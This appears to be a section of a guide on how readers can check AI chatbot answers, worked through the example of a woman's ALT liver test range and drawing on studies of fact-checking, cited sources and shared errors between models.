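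A check is useful only if its result could change what the reader does. If the woman will discuss the test with her doctor tomorrow either way, she can skip the check. Language models often run checks that aren't worthwhile. In one scenario from *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), testing an unreliable partner cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models ran the test.

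Checking also takes more effort as it becomes more thorough. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who first looks for obvious errors and then turns to more demanding methods, such as redoing the work or asking an expert. In one of its examples, a check of thoroughness *s*, from 0 to 1, takes *s* + *s*²/2 units of effort, so the second half of a full check takes 40% more effort than the first. It therefore makes sense to start with the easy steps and stop when the next one isn't worth the effort.

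A reader can also ignore the answer. The simulated users in *PA-User* (2026) choose whether to accept, verify or discard an item, depending on their trust, the stakes and how much effort they have left. Discarding an answer is sensible when a better source is easy to reach, as official forms and medicine leaflets often are.

A quarter of the people Ryser and colleagues questioned said they decided whether to check an answer by considering the consequences of an error. That is a better rule than one participant's habit of checking only when an answer seemed wrong or unclear, because dangerous errors, such as a range of 10 to 50, often look plausible.

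### The claim and the question

The answer about ALT contains several claims, and most don't matter to the woman's decision. To find the one that does, she can ask whether she would act differently if each claim were false. She would call her doctor if the upper limit were below 42, whereas learning that ALT came mainly from some other organ might only puzzle her.

The sentence about the range contains two claims, that a range of 10 to 50 exists and that it applies to her. People who check carefully often split sentences like this. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 22 people fact-check an article. Fifteen of them broke claims into parts or questioned the statistical reasoning, and one said "there are two claims within the claim".

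The question may contain a mistake too, and a system may not point it out. In the February news test, GPT-5 accepted false premises nearly two-thirds of the time. A reader can look for a false premise by writing down what the question assumes. "What is the normal range for ALT?" assumes that there is one normal range, which the woman has no particular reason to believe. She can then ask, "Does the normal range for ALT depend on who is tested?"

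A more specific question also makes the answer easier to judge. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students had about twice the odds of judging an AI answer correctly when the question was well specified. The benefit was larger among students who had taken a course on using AI, who also asked more follow-up questions after a vague question. Here, the woman could add her age, her sex and any medicines she takes.

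### Opening the cited page

The woman opens the hospital's page and uses the browser's search to look for "50". She finds the number in a table and reads the headings above and beside it.

| What she checks | What she finds | What it means for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | "10–50" in the row for ALT | The figure is genuine |
| Date | Revised in March 2026 | The page is recent |
| Place | The hospital's own laboratory, which did not run her test | Her laboratory may use another range |
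| Scope | The column is headed "Men"; the one for women gives 10–35 | The range does not apply to her |

Her result of 42 is within the range for men but above the range for women. The system took a correct number from a good, current page and dropped one word. If the link jumps straight to "10–50", she needs to read the text around the highlighted words.

The most important of these details depends on the question. Dates matter for prices and officeholders, and places matter for laws and deadlines. Scope is the easiest to overlook because it covers so many things, such as whether a study tested adults or children, or whether a figure describes a planned bridge or the finished one. A recent revision date may mislead, since an editor can update one paragraph and leave an old figure in the next.

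### Claims that are nearly right

A real figure applied too broadly is hard to catch, even for people looking for errors. Nguyen-Truong and colleagues used an article about the film industry, accompanied by data on 1,724 films. They planted six claims in the article: three true, two misleading and one that could not be settled from the data. Participants had a browser extension with four tools: an automatic AI check, an AI chat, a searchable table of the data and a chart builder.

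| Type of claim | Automatic check gave the right verdict | People gave the right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| True | 44 of 45 | 42 of 45 |
| Misleading | 12 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| Impossible to settle from the data | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All | 71% | 76% |

Most of the mistakes involved one misleading claim, that audiences universally prefer serious stories. The evidence given for it was a true statistic, that dramas had the highest average rating. Someone who checked only the rating would have found it in the data and approved the whole claim. People's average confidence in their verdicts was 6.35 out of 7, so being confident did not mean they had caught the problem.

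People most often started with an AI tool and then confirmed its result by hand. On 55 occasions, they ran the automatic check and then built a chart to audit it. Ten of the 22 people treated their own chart as the deciding evidence, sometimes overruling the AI. Looking at the data, like opening a cited page, means the reader no longer depends on the model's account of the evidence. But it takes skill, so people who found charts difficult had to rely on AI tools they trusted less.

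The study can't show how much any of the tools helped, because every participant had all four. Most participants were also comfortable with data, so other readers might do worse. The study's clearest practical lesson is to check the conclusion separately from the number it is based on.

### What a supported claim reveals

Oumi's counts, published by Webb, allow a rough calculation of how much more likely an answer is to be right when the passage is there and seems to fit. This is possible because Oumi recorded both whether each claim in an AI Overview had support and whether the overview answered its question correctly.

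| Claims | In correct answers | In incorrect answers | Chance that the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 63% | 4% | 63 / 67 = 94% |
| Unsupported | 29% | 4% | 29 / 33 = 88% |
| All | 92% | 8% | 92% |

A claim picked at random from the 4,876 has a 92% chance of coming from a correct answer. That chance rises to 94% if a reader finds that the cited sources support the claim, and falls to 88% if they don't. Support makes so little difference because it was common in both kinds of answer. The sources supported about 68% of the claims in correct answers (63 of every 92) and about half of those in incorrect ones.

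These percentages are rounded, which matters most for the small ones. If each 4% could be anything from 3.5% to 4.5%, the 94% could be between 93% and 95%, and the 88% between 87% and 89%. Errors by Oumi's judge models add uncertainty.

More importantly, the calculation is for a claim picked at random, not the one that answers the question. An answer may be correct despite an unsupported detail about something else, or wrong even though several of its details are supported. Checking the claim that answers the question should reveal more, but Oumi did not publish separate figures for such claims. Oumi also counted a claim as unsupported whether the source contradicted it or just didn't mention it. The woman has found that the source contradicts the claim that matters most to her, so she has much more reason to doubt the answer than the fall from 92% to 88% suggests.

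### A second opinion from the same source

Since a supporting page can share the answer's mistake, a careful reader also wants an independent source. Two sources are independent if a mistake in one would not produce the same mistake in the other. Two AI systems may look independent but fail this test. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the journalist Germain falsely claimed on a personal web page to be the world's best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. ChatGPT and Google's AI both repeated the claim, so anyone who used one to check the other would have found agreement based on a single blog post. Claude did not repeat it, so asking a third system might have raised a doubt.

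Models can also share mistakes without sharing a page. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

both accept it = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are unrelated, *ρ* is zero and both models accept only 0.5% of false claims. If the weaker model accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, both accept 5%, and using the two together catches no more false claims than using the better model alone.

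Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 between models' written verdicts in one of their comparisons. With that correlation, both models in this example would accept the same 2.1% of false claims. The weaker model would disagree with 57% of the better model's errors, compared with 90% if their errors were unrelated. The models in the study judged fixed claims without searching the web. Comparing two systems could easily catch fewer errors if both read the same faulty page.

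Two very good models can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when both models in a pair got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option more often than the one time in three expected by chance. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors.

Asking the same system again is usually an even weaker check. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed graduate-level science questions that GPT-4.1 had answered 50 times each, without web search. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The questions were hard and the model is old, so the rate will be much lower for everyday questions.

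Disagreement is more informative. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that one model's uncertainty about another's answer was a useful sign of error, even when the models were the same size. A second system may also find different pages. In Tannenbaum's one-day test of four systems, 509 of the 528 cited pages appeared in only one system's citations. The reader still has to check where each page got its figure.

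Switching systems also changes answers more than asking again does. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) collected 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026, using questions that called for a list. Two answers from the same system to the same question had different first items 32% of the time, and answers from different systems differed more. Asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first every time. Perplexity named the same three sports every time, and Kambala wasn't one of them, so asking Perplexity again would not have revealed the disagreement. The disagreement doesn't show that any system was wrong, because a question like this can have several good answers.

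A second model may also notice different faults when it reviews a text. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers looked for 150 errors planted in software and documents. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors between them, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song could not fully verify the records of the original model's reviews.

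A second chatbot is therefore most useful for finding objections and new pages. The reader should ask it the question without pasting in the first answer, then open the pages it cites. In the liver example, another chatbot might also answer "10 to 50" because it took the range from a different hospital's column for men. That agreement would not show that the range applied to her, but a reply that gave separate ranges for men and women would help her find the problem.

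Professional fact-checkers often leave a page to see what other sources say about it, a method called *lateral reading*. *Althea* cites research in which teaching this method improved people's accuracy. It also cites a finding that asking people to search online about a false claim can make them believe it more, so a search helps only if the reader can tell a good source from a bad one. Practice may help readers tell the difference. In the *Althea* experiment, people who had searched for themselves kept their advantage on claims that no group had seen before, but the comparison is less secure because the researchers added the self-search group in a later phase.

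The woman's best independent source is the report from the laboratory that tested her blood. Laboratories usually print their own range beside each result, and hers lists 10 to 33 for women. The upper limit differs slightly from the hospital's 35, but her result of 42 is above both. She can't learn from the report why her ALT is raised or whether it matters, so she calls her doctor, who knows her medical history and medicines.
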